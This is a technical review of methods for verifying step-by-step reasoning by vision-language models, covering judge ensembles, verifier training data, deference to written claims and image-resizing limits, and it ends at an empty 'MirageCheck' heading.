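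*A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method, whose best gain was much larger. Using the same formula, it raised the score on CV-Bench-2D, a test of counting and spatial relationships, by 22.2 points, from 49.27% to 71.51%. But *VERDICT* reports 74.27% for the same model on the same benchmark without verification, so most of the gain probably comes from the low baseline.

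Disagreement among the judges was a fairly weak sign of error. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, 62% of accepted candidates came from traces that ended in the right answer, compared with 54% of those rejected for too much disagreement despite a high enough average. Ranking all the candidates without rejecting any worked slightly better on this benchmark, at 60.31% against 59.02% with rejection.

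The prompts may explain some of this disagreement. The logic judge has to give a low score to any step that introduces information with no basis in the question or earlier steps, and a step that reads a value from a chart introduces such information. If the judge follows this rule literally, it could give 0.3 to the correct statement that the 2020 bar is at 40, while the other two judges give 0.9. As in the example above, the system would then reject a correct step because its judges were applying different rules.

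### How independent are three copies of one model?

Suppose three judges each check the 2020 bar and miss the misreading 30% of the time. All three will miss it 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they always make the same errors.

VERDICT's judges share weights and an image encoder, so they are likely to misread the same blurred label. Their prompts make them look for different problems, but only the image judge focuses on comparing the step with the chart. If it misreads a bar, the other two are unlikely to correct it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the judges are confidently wrong, but they leave measuring how often this happens to future work.

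The solver is also a copy of the same model, so the main results are a form of self-verification. Sinha and colleagues tested the same judges on solvers from three other model families, using 3DSRBench. Accuracy rose by 2.45, 3.56 and 4.00 points, compared with 2.90 for the judges' own family. Two of the three gains were larger than 2.90, which gives some support to using judges from another family, but the third was smaller and the test covers only one benchmark.

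Replacing the image judge with a larger model from another family would be a more direct way to reduce shared errors. Judge quality matters, since VERDICT with 2-billion-parameter judges scored 0.44 points below the unverified solver on 3DSRBench.

### Error types, confidence and critiques

A verifier can also name the kind of error it has found. In *LM²*, an early text-only system, Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter verifier to sort a solver's mistakes into nine classes and explain its choice. Four classes describe the kind of mistake: conceptual, computational, procedural or misunderstanding the question. Another four give its position: the first step, the first half, the second half or the last step. The ninth is "no mistake".

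The error's class determines whether another model writes a new sub-question for the solver. Conceptual or procedural mistakes, misunderstandings and errors in the first step trigger one, but a calculation error later in the answer does not. The solver never receives a correction in either case.

Juneja and colleagues also trained the model that writes the sub-questions in two ways, once on only the kind of mistake and once on only its position. Training on the kind gave better results for nine of 12 groups of science and maths exam questions and equal results for the other three. This suggests that the kind of mistake is more useful than its rough position, at least for a model that rewrites questions. For images, the list of kinds of mistake would also need to include misreading the image.

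Numbered classes can cause the same sort of confusion as numbered passages. The prompt that Juneja and colleagues used to create training labels gives "1,4" as the code for a conceptual mistake in the first step. In the prompt's list, 4 means misunderstanding the question, so the code should be "1,5". A written label such as "image reading" is harder to mix up.

*Agent0-VL* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses one VLM that alternates between solving a problem and checking its own steps. For each step, it returns a correctness score from −1 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a critique of at most two sentences. It can also use tools, for example to run code, and records whether it did.

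Separating the score from the confidence is useful because a single score of 0.5 doesn't show whether the verifier is sure that a step is wrong or unable to tell. But Agent0-VL triggers a repair only when confidence is below 0.7, whatever the score. It may therefore repair a correct step that the verifier is unsure about, but it won't repair a step that the verifier is 95% sure is wrong. In training, the confident rejection still lowers the solver's reward, but that doesn't fix the current answer.

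A system with a separate verifier could use both the score and the confidence. It would send a step back to the solver when the score is low and confidence is high, and run a second check when confidence is low, perhaps with an enlarged part of the image.

Liu and colleagues also retrained the model without the repair stage. Its accuracy on chart questions fell from 87.3% to 86.1%, and its average on maths benchmarks fell from 59.4% to 57.5%. Because they removed the whole repair process, the comparison doesn't show how much the written critique contributed.

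### A specimen prompt for the chart question

For the museum question, the verifier could receive the chart at full resolution, the question and the solver's full trace, along with this prompt:

> Check the solution to the question about this chart. Split each step into separate claims. Read each value from the chart before comparing it with the solution, and redo each calculation. Mark each claim as correct, wrong or unclear. Do not mark a claim as wrong for reasonable rounding, different wording or using common knowledge. Quote each wrong claim, classify the error as image reading, calculation, logic or misunderstood question, and state what the chart or calculation shows. Check that the final answer follows from the claims and answers the question. Then accept or reject the answer and the reasoning separately, giving a confidence from 0 to 1 for each verdict.

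A good reply would contain these findings:

| Claim | Finding | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2019 bar is at 60" | Correct | None | None |
| "The 2020 bar is at 30" | Wrong | Image reading | The bar reaches 40 |
| "60 divided by 30 is 2.5" | Wrong | Calculation | 60 divided by 30 is 2, but this step should divide 60 by 40 |

The verifier would then reject both the answer and the reasoning, with a confidence of perhaps 0.95 for each. If the model had misread both bars but still answered 1.5, the two verdicts would differ.

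The prompt doesn't ask the verifier for the correct final answer, because the solver can work it out from the corrections. The program that reads the verifier's reply should check that the parts of the reply agree, since a verifier can list an error and still accept the reasoning.

### What the solver can do with each output

The same check can produce anything from a single word to a full correction. These options differ in how much they help the solver.

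| Output | Example | What it makes possible | What the solver still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Reject | The solver can try again | What went wrong |
| Score | 0.1 out of 1 | The system can rank several attempts | What went wrong |
| Verdict with confidence | Reject, 0.55 | The system can ask for a second check | What may have gone wrong |
| Error type | Image reading | The solver can look at the chart again | Which value is wrong |
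| Error location | The 2020 bar | The solver can reread that bar and keep the 2019 value | The correct value |
| Written correction | The 2020 bar reaches 40 | The solver can divide 60 by 40 and answer 1.5 | Whether the correction is right, unless it rereads the bar |

More specific feedback is more useful when it is right but can do more harm when it is wrong. If the verifier misreads the 2020 bar as 45 and the solver uses that value, the new answer will be 1.33. Pointing to the bar without giving a value avoids passing on that mistake, but a small solver may read 30 again.

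If the verifier reads this kind of chart clearly more accurately than the solver, it should give the value. If the two are about equally accurate, it should give only the location, and the system should keep the verifier's reading to compare with the solver's second attempt. If the two readings still disagree, another model or a person can check that one bar.

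## Training a verifier

Without training as verifiers, VLMs tend to accept incorrect reasoning steps. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had several VLMs mark each step of solutions to questions about images as correct or incorrect. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 out of 100 at recognizing correct steps but 19.2 at recognizing incorrect ones, because it rarely marked a step as incorrect.

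Using a larger model as the verifier improved accuracy only slightly. InternVL2.5-8B answered each question eight times, and choosing one of the eight answers at random gave an average accuracy of 33.0% across seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 33.2% when InternVL2.5-8B chose the answer and 34.2% when InternVL2.5-78B did. It was 41.2% with VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter verifier that Wang and colleagues trained for this task.

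The likely reason is that the untrained models learned from data containing few wrong solutions with the errors marked. Ordinary training data pairs an image and a question with a correct answer, and sometimes with a correct solution. Marking errors by hand is slow. 13 annotators took three days to label the 26,950 steps in VisualProcessBench. At that rate, labeling the 2 million steps in VisualPRM's training data would take one person about 2,900 working days. Researchers therefore generate most labels automatically, and each method introduces its own kind of error.

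### Planting errors in correct answers

Inserting errors into an answer makes their locations known. *Critic-V*, an early example from 2024, had GPT-4o insert between one and five false details into correct answers to image questions. Three VLMs then wrote critiques listing the false details they found. The researchers scored the critiques with a formula and used the scores to form 29,012 pairs of a better and a worse critique. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better critique more likely and the worse one less likely.

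*Critic-V* scores each critique by dividing the number of errors that appear in both the critique and the list of planted errors by the number that appear in either. Suppose GPT-4o plants two errors. A critique that lists only one of them scores 1/2, or 1/3 if it also lists a false error. A critique that lists both and a false error scores 2/3. GPT-4o also grades each critique out of 10, and *Critic-V* adds a tenth of that grade to the score, so the overlap and the grade can each contribute up to 1 point.

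The method's first weakness is that the errors planted for training, like those planted for testing, may look nothing like a solver's real errors. In one training example, GPT-4o changed the metal support of a market sign into a giant golden octopus.

The labels can also be wrong. In a geometry example, two angles lie along a straight line and one is 50°, so the other must be 130°. GPT-4o kept this step from the original answer but surrounded it with nonsense about hidden treasure. The critique that the formula ranked higher calls the 130° unfounded, so training on that pair teaches the critic to reject a correct step.

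The trained critic helped solvers when they answered, read its critique and answered again. On MathVista, a set of maths questions with images, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 61.4% to 73.2%, compared with 63.4% when an untrained copy of the model wrote the critiques. Across three solvers and eight benchmarks, the only score that fell was Qwen2-VL-7B's on MMStar, from 60.7% to 56.2%.

The critic trained on answers from existing datasets, not from these solvers, so it did carry over to solvers it had not seen in training. With the critic, DeepSeek-VL-7B gained an average of 6.9 points, LLaVA-v1.5-7B gained 8.1, and Qwen2-VL-7B gained 3.2. But the critic's starting model was much stronger than the two solvers that gained most. Qwen2-VL-7B alone beat DeepSeek-VL-7B with the critic on seven of the eight benchmarks.

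### Labelling a step by what follows it

VisualPRM's training data requires a known answer to each question but no deliberately inserted errors. Models from the InternVL2.5 series wrote four solutions to each question, each with at most 12 steps. From the end of each step, a model wrote 16 continuations. The share that reached the known answer estimates how promising the solution is at that point. Wang and colleagues labelled a step correct if at least one continuation reached the known answer.

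For the museum question, whose answer is 1.5, the results might look like this:

| Solution so far ends with | Continuations that reach 1.5 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The 2019 bar is at 60" | 10 of 16 | Correct |
| "The 2020 bar is at 30" | 1 of 16 | Correct |
| "60 divided by 30 is 2.5" | 0 of 16 | Wrong |

The second label is wrong. The one successful continuation may include a corrected reading of the chart, or a division error that happened to give the right answer. Training on this example would teach the verifier to reject the arithmetic and accept the misread bar.

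Such mistakes can be common. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of the 16 will do so 56% of the time. Some correct steps are also counted as wrong. If a question is so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time even from a correct step, all 16 continuations will fail 44% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tried three stricter rules, and all of them made the verifier worse. Average accuracy when choosing among eight answers fell from 41.1% to between 40.0% and 40.5%. With a higher threshold, fewer steps are labelled correct because of a lucky continuation, but more correct steps on hard questions are labelled as errors. Labelling each step by whether it raised or lowered the success rate did worse still, at 37.4%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise. When the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 16 continuations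 has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so a small change from one step to the next is weak evidence that the step helped or hurt.

The labels can be inconsistent. In one example from the dataset, a solution to a question about a letter includes a step that gives the letter's date as 11/20, and nine of the 16 continuations from that step succeeded. The last step gives 11/20 as the final answer and has a success rate of zero. The rule therefore labels the earlier step correct and the last step wrong, even though both give the same date.

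About 10% of the steps in the finished dataset are labeled "wrong". The verifier learns to predict a plus or minus sign after each step, and a solution's score is the average probability of a plus. Wang and colleagues also trained a verifier on nearly the same data with one label for each whole solution. With InternVL2.5-8B as the solver, it reached 39.7%, compared with 41.2% for VisualPRM, so the step labels helped even though they were noisy.

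### Searching for solutions and filtering the checks

Labels alone don't teach a verifier to explain its judgments, so Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on complete written checks in *MM-Verify*. They first needed long solutions to check, both right and wrong, because the solutions in existing datasets were often very short. They generated these with a tree search, in which a model writes several possible next steps, tries out answers from each, and explores further from the steps where more of the answers are right.

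GPT-4o then checked each solution step by step. A program kept only the checks whose verdicts agreed with the answer key, and Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on them. This first verifier wrote more checks, which the researchers passed through a similar filter and used to train a second version, MM-Verifier. New data was cheaper in the second round because it didn't require GPT-4o.

The filter tests the verdict but not the explanation. For the museum solution, it would keep a check that rejected 2.5 because "the 2019 bar is at 70". Suppose GPT-4o finds the real error in 60 of 100 wrong solutions and guesses on the other 40, getting the verdict right half the time. The filter keeps the 60 sound checks and 20 of the guesses, so a quarter of the checks it keeps have the right verdict without a sound reason.

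When a solution reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, the filter discards any check that catches the error and rejects the solution, because that verdict disagrees with the answer key, while checks that miss the error stay in the training data.

In an example showcased by Sun and colleagues, MM-Verifier reaches the correct verdict but gives a faulty explanation. A solver works out an angle as 140° and then gives its final answer as 10°. MM-Verifier correctly works out that the angle is 40° and rejects the answer, but its explanation wrongly credits the solver with having found 40°. Someone using only the verdict would not notice this error. A solver given the explanation as feedback could keep its faulty reasoning and change only the last line.

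### Labels from a stronger judge

A capable model can also label the steps directly. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write solutions that describe the image before reasoning about it. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked the steps of each solution in order and stopped at the first error. The dataset has about 290,000 solutions, and 86% of the errors o4-mini found were in the image descriptions.

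The judge may misread the image. If o4-mini reads the 2020 bar as 35, it will mark the correct reading of 40 as an error, and the new verifier will learn from that wrong label. As a partial safeguard, Ong and colleagues also generated 16 continuations from each step and dropped solutions that o4-mini approved but the continuations gave reason to doubt. They had no such safeguard for the errors o4-mini reported.

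The judge, o4-mini, and the continuations agreed on only about 20% of the samples marked as incorrect. Part of the disagreement may come from the questions, since more than two-thirds of the solutions are for visual pattern puzzles with eight answer options. If 16 continuations from a wrong step simply guess, at least one will be right 88% of the time, so the continuation method would rarely find an error there. The judge found an error in 99% of the puzzle solutions, either because GPT-4.1 read the puzzles badly or because o4-mini marked errors too readily. Verifiers trained on o4-mini's labels chose better answers than those trained on continuations alone, at each threshold tested.

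Training on errors in image descriptions made the verifiers much better at detecting them. Ong and colleagues tested this with 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzle images and 1,000 copies with one subtle change each. Verifiers trained without such errors scored 33.3, the same as marking every description correct. Training with them raised the 3-billion-parameter verifier's score from 46.8 to 66.8 and the 7-billion-parameter verifier's from 56.3 to 70.3. A verifier meant to catch misread charts therefore needs misread charts in its training data, but only about 16,000 of the solutions in this dataset are about charts.

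When the two verifiers chose among answers from four different solvers, the larger one's average accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.1 points higher. The smaller one was better at finding incorrect steps on VisualProcessBench, with an overall score of 61.9 against 58.6. It also scored slightly above the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which Wang and colleagues measured at 60.5. The larger verifier did better on the test of subtle changes to image descriptions, so it may still be the better choice when most errors come from misreading.

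### Gains over a simple vote

A system that samples several answers can choose the most common one without a verifier, which is called majority voting. The table compares majority voting with selection by a trained verifier. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks for VisualPRM, the score on MathVista for MM-Verifier, and the average over four benchmarks for Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, the larger of Ong and colleagues' verifiers.

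| Verifier | Solver | One answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Trained verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| VisualPRM | MiniCPM-V2.6 | 29.5 | 33.2 | 37.5 |
| MM-Verifier | Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.5 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| MM-Verifier | Llama-3.2-11B | 46.5 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Gemma3-12B | 47.7 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
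| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | Gemma3-27B | 51.3 | 59.7 | 59.6 |

In six of the seven rows, voting alone gives at least half of the improvement over a single answer. For Gemma3-27B, the verifier added nothing to voting. The trained verifiers do much better than untrained ones. On MathVista, using Qwen2-VL-72B as an untrained judge gave 55.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 46.5% for Llama-3.2-11B, both well below majority voting.

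VisualPRM was trained on solutions by InternVL2.5 models, but it improved MiniCPM-V2.6, whose solutions were not in the training data, nearly as much as InternVL2.5-8B. It also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 41.4% to 45.1%. Ong and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions by GPT-4.1, so its training data included none from the solvers they tested. The verifier helped most of those solvers, but it raised MiniCPM-V2.6 only from 38.1% to 40.1% across five benchmarks.

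A verifier that helps one solver can lower another's scores. When Ong and colleagues tried VisualPRM on solvers it had not been tested with before, it raised Gemma3-12B's average over five benchmarks by about 3 points. But on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions where VisualPRM had helped before, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 66.0% to 62.4%, while Qwen-VL-PRM-7B raised it to 67.6%.

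### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a verifier without written checks for it to imitate. The verifier reads a solution, writes its own check and gives a verdict. If the verdict matches the answer key, the verifier receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded text more likely.

A verifier that guesses at random between the two verdicts gets the reward half the time on a balanced set of solutions. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can also get the reward by following superficial patterns. Rejecting the museum solution for the wrong reason is rewarded as much as rejecting it because of the misread bar, so the reward does not favor the better explanation.

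*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) gives text-only examples in which a verifier's explanation contradicts its verdict. In one, Qwen3-8B, used as an untrained verifier, checks a solver's answer of 54 to a counting problem whose correct answer is 48. It correctly rejects the answer, but in its feedback it recalculates the count, also gets 54, concludes that the solver was right and advises it to keep the wrong answer.

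Wu and Raghunathan tested verifiers in a loop of up to 20 rounds, in which the solver revised its answer after every rejection. Training the verifier with rewards for its verdicts alone improved the final answers only marginally.

One way to train a verifier uses the fact that errors are easier to find with a correct solution at hand. A teacher and a student start as the same model, but only the teacher is given the reference solution. The student writes a check, and training moves its probability for each next word toward the teacher's. Training also rewards correct verdicts. At test time, the student works without the reference. Training the student only on checks written by the teacher gave no improvement, perhaps because the student was never trained to continue from its own wording.

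On maths problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time, the loop reached 20.6% accuracy with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. With a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, it reached 26.4%. The larger Qwen3-32B, answering once without a verifier, reached 17.8%, though it used far less computation than 20 rounds of checking and revision. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

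To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one. On the first set of maths problems, the untrained verifier's feedback added 5.2 points over a bare notice that the answer was wrong, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2. Part of the benefit of training therefore came from better explanations, but they were still far from reliable. In a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier called the solver's figure of 140 hours incorrect, then calculated the correct figure as 140 hours.

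These tests used no images, and the solvers were Qwen3-8B and a further-trained version of it, so they show little about unfamiliar solvers. Images also add a difficulty, because the teacher can catch a solver's misreading of a chart without looking at the chart. If its reference solution gives the 2020 bar as 40, it can flag any other value. The student has to read the bar itself, and if it can't, imitating the teacher may only teach it to sound certain.

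### Rewarding the explanation as well

Zhang and colleagues reward the verifier for showing where an error is. The verifier judges whether an image matches a written prompt and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the part that is wrong. The reward is the area shared by this box and a reference box, divided by the total area the two cover. If the boxes are the same size and overlap by half, the reward is 1/3.

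They compared the boxes with written explanations, which a separate language model scored against a reference explanation. The two were practically equal in accuracy, although the abstract describes the boxes as better. On ViVerBench, a test of judgments about images, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and 67.0% with text. The boxes have the advantage of being scored by a simple formula instead of a judge model. This cut the time for each training step from about 11 minutes to 9, and it prevents the verifier from raising its score by exploiting a judge model's mistakes.

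The verifier's score also depended on how the two rewards were combined. In the first version, the verifier earned credit for a box only if its verdict was right, so it learned nothing about where errors are from the faulty images it failed to recognize. Zhang and colleagues then split the training into two separate tasks, rewarding verdicts on all images and boxes on a second copy of the faulty ones. This raised the score from 67.1% to 68.0%. The same method raised the score of OmniVerifier-7B, which had already been trained on verdicts alone, from 65.0% to 66.8%.

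These gains are small. On the chart questions in ViVerBench, Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 54.0% to 57.2%. The verifier judges finished images rather than another model's reasoning, so its benefit for checking a solver is untested. Still, the idea should be easy to apply to charts. A program that draws a chart has the value and position of every bar, so it can automatically plant a misreading, recalculate the answer and supply the correct box. Such an error would closely resemble the museum solver's, unlike the golden octopus.

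### When learning to judge improves solving

Training a model as a verifier can also make it better at answering questions. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to pick the better of two responses to a question about an image. The trained model also answered questions better than the original, scoring an average of 5.7 points higher across 26 benchmarks.

Wu and Raghunathan found a related effect in text when they trained a solver to revise its answers using a trained verifier's feedback. The solver's accuracy on first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier of their two sets of maths problems. Continuing its ordinary training for the same number of steps brought no improvement. The reward came from the answer key, so the verifier contributed only feedback.

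Training a model as a verifier may make it better than the solver at answering the question, even if it was too weak to replace the solver before. Anyone choosing between using the model as a verifier and having it answer directly therefore has to compare the two options again after training.

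## Making the verifier check the image

A verifier can miss the museum solver's misread bar in three ways. It may misread the image, taking the 2020 bar to be at 30 as the solver did. It may defer to the text, accepting the solver's 30 even though it would answer 40 if asked directly. Or the software that prepares the image may shrink it so much that the detail is lost before the image reaches the language model. The verdict is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show which problem to fix.

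### Misreading and deference

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* measured misreading and deference separately. The researchers paired correct responses to image questions with copies in which a model had made only the visual claims false, by changing details such as a color, a count or a position, and left the reasoning intact. A judge made an error if it failed to rate the correct response above the copy. The researchers also asked the judge about the image directly. They counted the error as misreading if the judge got that question wrong too, and as deference to the response if it answered correctly.

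Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors on 30.5% of the pairs, with 14.0 points from misreading and 16.4 from deference. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained as a judge, made errors on 23.5%, with 9.4 points from misreading and 14.1 from deference. The split is approximate because a judge that can't see the detail may still guess the right answer to the direct question, and its error then counts as deference.

The researchers then trained a version of Flex-Judge, called Perception-Judge, to rank three responses: the correct one, a copy with false visual claims, and a copy with both false visual claims and bad reasoning. Its error rate was 14.3%, with deference down by almost half from Flex-Judge's level (14.1 to 7.6 points) and misreading down by less than a third (9.4 to 6.7). The training may therefore do more to make a judge use what it sees than to help it see accurately. But the researchers planted the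 errors in both the training and test data, so the benefit could be smaller on mistakes a solver makes itself.

Verifiers are more likely to defer to an answer that is rich in detail. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had VLM judges choose between two answers to a question about an image and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4o, without the image, labelled which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning it had more explanation, facts or context. The judges agreed with people far more often when people had preferred the more informative answer. On one benchmark, the gap in accuracy was 59.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

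In one case, the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the image didn't show the name. The other gave an invented name, supposedly written on a bench, and the judge chose it. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered correctly.

Informative answers are usually longer, but making the answers equally long reduced the gaps only to 44.6 and 33.7 points. Removing the image lowered the judges' accuracy on this benchmark by less than three points. The labels may explain some of the gaps, since people may have found it harder to choose when the less informative answer was better.

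Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge write a corrected version of the answers, removing whatever conflicts with the image, and then compare each answer with that version. This improved performance by up to 9.8%. On the museum question, the judge would first write a solution with the 2020 bar at 40, and the solver's 30 would not match it. The method depends on the judge reading the bar correctly, so it helps more when the judge defers to the solver than when it misreads the image.

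These judges compared two answers, so the gaps don't translate into a false acceptance rate for a verifier that checks one solution. But the same risk applies, because a verifier may be more likely to accept a trace that describes the 2020 bar as "ending exactly at the gridline marked 30" than one that gives only the number, even though the description adds no evidence.

### False statements in a model's own thinking

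A written claim can override an image that the model could easily have read correctly. In the experiment described earlier, Lyu and colleagues planted a false statement in a model's thinking. On natural scenes, ten VLMs recovered the right answer 50% of the time when given the image and 86% when given text. The 3,000 questions also covered charts and maths problems shown as images.

Accuracy on natural scenes was 94% when a neutral sentence replaced the false statement, so the interruption itself did little harm. Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the result either, because the models recovered on only 47.5% of the questions for which they gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99 when nothing was inserted.

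Increasing the verifier's size helped only partly. In the Qwen3.5 family, recovery on natural scenes was 37% at both 4 and 9 billion parameters and 50% at 35 billion. With text, it was already 89% at 4 billion. The largest of these models uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so the comparison is a weak test of what a much larger verifier could do.

When InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B adopted a false statement about a natural scene, they still gave the object in question more attention than they gave the rest of the image. Artificially strengthening their attention to the image changed recovery by −2.7 to +4.7 points.

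A separate verifier, by contrast, reads the false claim in its prompt, and the claim comes from another model. Lyu and colleagues tested a closer case by moving the false statement from the model's thinking to the user's prompt, which had opposite effects on different models. On natural scenes, Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. A model that catches false statements in its own thinking may therefore be poor at questioning what it reads in a prompt. These figures are not error rates for a verifier either, because the prompt didn't present the statement as work to check.

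Adding "Looking at the image" before the false statement lowered recovery on natural scenes for all ten models. A system could remove such phrases from a solver's trace before the verifier reads it, which would take little effort to try.

A reminder to check had mixed effects. Lyu and colleagues added the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" after the planted statement. Recovery on natural scenes rose for every model, by 2 to 15 points. But the reminder also made some models less accurate when the statement was true. Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy on chart questions with a true statement fell from 100% without the reminder to 77.6% with it.

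Training on examples worked better. Lyu and colleagues trained two models on traces that caught the false statement by checking the image. On new questions, recovery across the three subjects rose from 61.1% to 88.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% for MiMo-VL-7B. Accuracy with true statements stayed above 93%. Training on the same questions with true statements gave recovery rates of only 69.6% and 58.8%, respectively, so most of the benefit came from examples of errors being caught. As with Perception-Judge, the new questions contained the same kind of planted error as the training data.

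### Small models checking their own answers

Jin and colleagues studied errors that arose naturally. Their six small VLMs accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on five medical datasets. Overall, 48.5% of the models' verdicts were wrong.

The models also judged their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. Across more than 120,000 verdicts, a verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. For example, a verifier that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the lower figure and 90% at the higher one.

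Some verdicts barely depended on the answer. Jin and colleagues took 68 yes-or-no questions on which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted an answer, then showed the model the opposite answer. It accepted that answer too in 63 cases.

Hiding the answer should prevent this kind of deference, but a model that misreads a scan the first time is likely to misread it again, whether or not its earlier answer is shown. As noted earlier, 79.0% of the models' fresh attempts led back to the original error or something compatible with it, and only 8.3% were correct.

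Showing the models where to look didn't clearly help them tell right answers from wrong ones either. In a small test, Jin and colleagues marked the relevant region of the image, and the models accepted fewer answers of both kinds. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.6 points and of correct ones by 6.4. Cropping the image to that region was worse, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of correct ones by 23.8.

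Giving the verifier a fact that settled the question did help. Jin and colleagues asked five models to verify claims about whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The models gave a correct verdict in 48.3% of cases without help, in 57.3% when the prompt included the coordinate that decided the answer, and in 44.3% when it included a true but irrelevant coordinate. Even with the deciding coordinate, they failed to give a correct verdict in more than 40% of cases, so verification takes more than accurate perception.

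An older experiment found a similar weakness outside medicine. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Each model wrote four or eight answers to geometry and other visual maths questions and then picked the best one. Taking the most common answer was more accurate than the model's own choice in 19 of 20 comparisons.

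Wu and colleagues argue that these models verify better without the image, but in their results, removing it improved the model's choice in ten comparisons, worsened it in nine and made no difference in one. Still, a verifier that used the image well should nearly always do worse without it.

All of these are small models checking themselves. Neither study tested a much larger verifier from another family, which would probably repeat fewer of the solver's errors.

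### Details that never reach the language model

Many VLMs resize an image before processing it. To halve its width, a program replaces neighboring pixels with weighted averages, and different pixels can have the same average. In the simplest version, two pixels with brightness values of 100 and 100 become one pixel of 100, and so do two pixels with values of 120 and 80. A thin mark made of 120 and 80 pairs on a background of 100 is therefore visible in the original image but missing from the smaller one.

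Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this effect to create pairs of images that have different correct answers but become identical before they reach the model. Common resizing programs use whole-number weights, so the researchers could calculate exactly which pixel changes would cancel out. Halving an image with bicubic resizing, a standard method, cancels changes of +1, −3, +3 and −1 in four neighboring columns, or any whole-number multiple of those changes. In one pair, a maths diagram has three marks in one version and two in the other, and the two versions match in every pixel after resizing.

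It follows that no verifier can do better than chance on such a pair. Suppose it has to judge the statement "there are three marks", and it accepts the statement for the first image with probability p. The second image gives it exactly the same input, so it accepts the statement there with probability p too. It is right with probability p on the first image and 1 − p on the second, and its average accuracy is:

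(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

The result doesn't depend on p, so a larger language model, a longer chain of reasoning, a vote among many checks or an instruction to look again can't improve it. The system has to give the model new information, such as a higher-resolution crop of the original image.

Cakiroglu and colleagues built 45 such pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B. They confirmed that the processed data were identical in every pair, as were the model's scores in all 18 pairs for which they compared them. They also examined 20 resize settings and showed that their construction works for 17, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor, and is impossible for the other three.

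It is unknown how often natural mistakes arise this way. The researchers resized 200 benchmark images to suitable dimensions, but only 48 yielded a pair, and the marks were clearly legible in eight of those pairs. The construction also doesn't work when a model receives images at their original resolution. In ordinary charts, partial loss is probably more common than exact cancellation. A shrunken "30" and a shrunken "40" may still differ by a few gray pixels, but not enough for the model to tell them apart.

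Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested several ways of having a verifier take a second look at natural images, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,280 steps from VisualProcessBench. They measured how much each one changed the average probability that the verifier gave to the correct verdict. Telling it to look again added 0.2 points and further reasoning added nothing, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. An enlarged crop lowered the average by 2.1 points. But using the correct labels to choose the best of ten crops raised it by 3.5 points, so a closer look can help if the crop shows the right part of the image. For the museum chart, the solver's trace indicates which part to crop because it mentions the 2020 bar.

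To get a rough idea of which problem it has, a team can collect wrong answers that the verifier accepted and ask the verifier narrow questions about the images. For the museum solution, it would ask what value the 2020 bar reaches, first showing the whole chart and then an enlarged crop of that bar and the axis. If the verifier reads the bar correctly from the whole chart, that suggests it deferred to the solution. If it reads the bar correctly only from the crop, the team should try a higher resolution. If it fails both times, it probably can't read this kind of chart reliably, and the team needs a different verifier or a separate data-extraction tool.

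### MirageCheck

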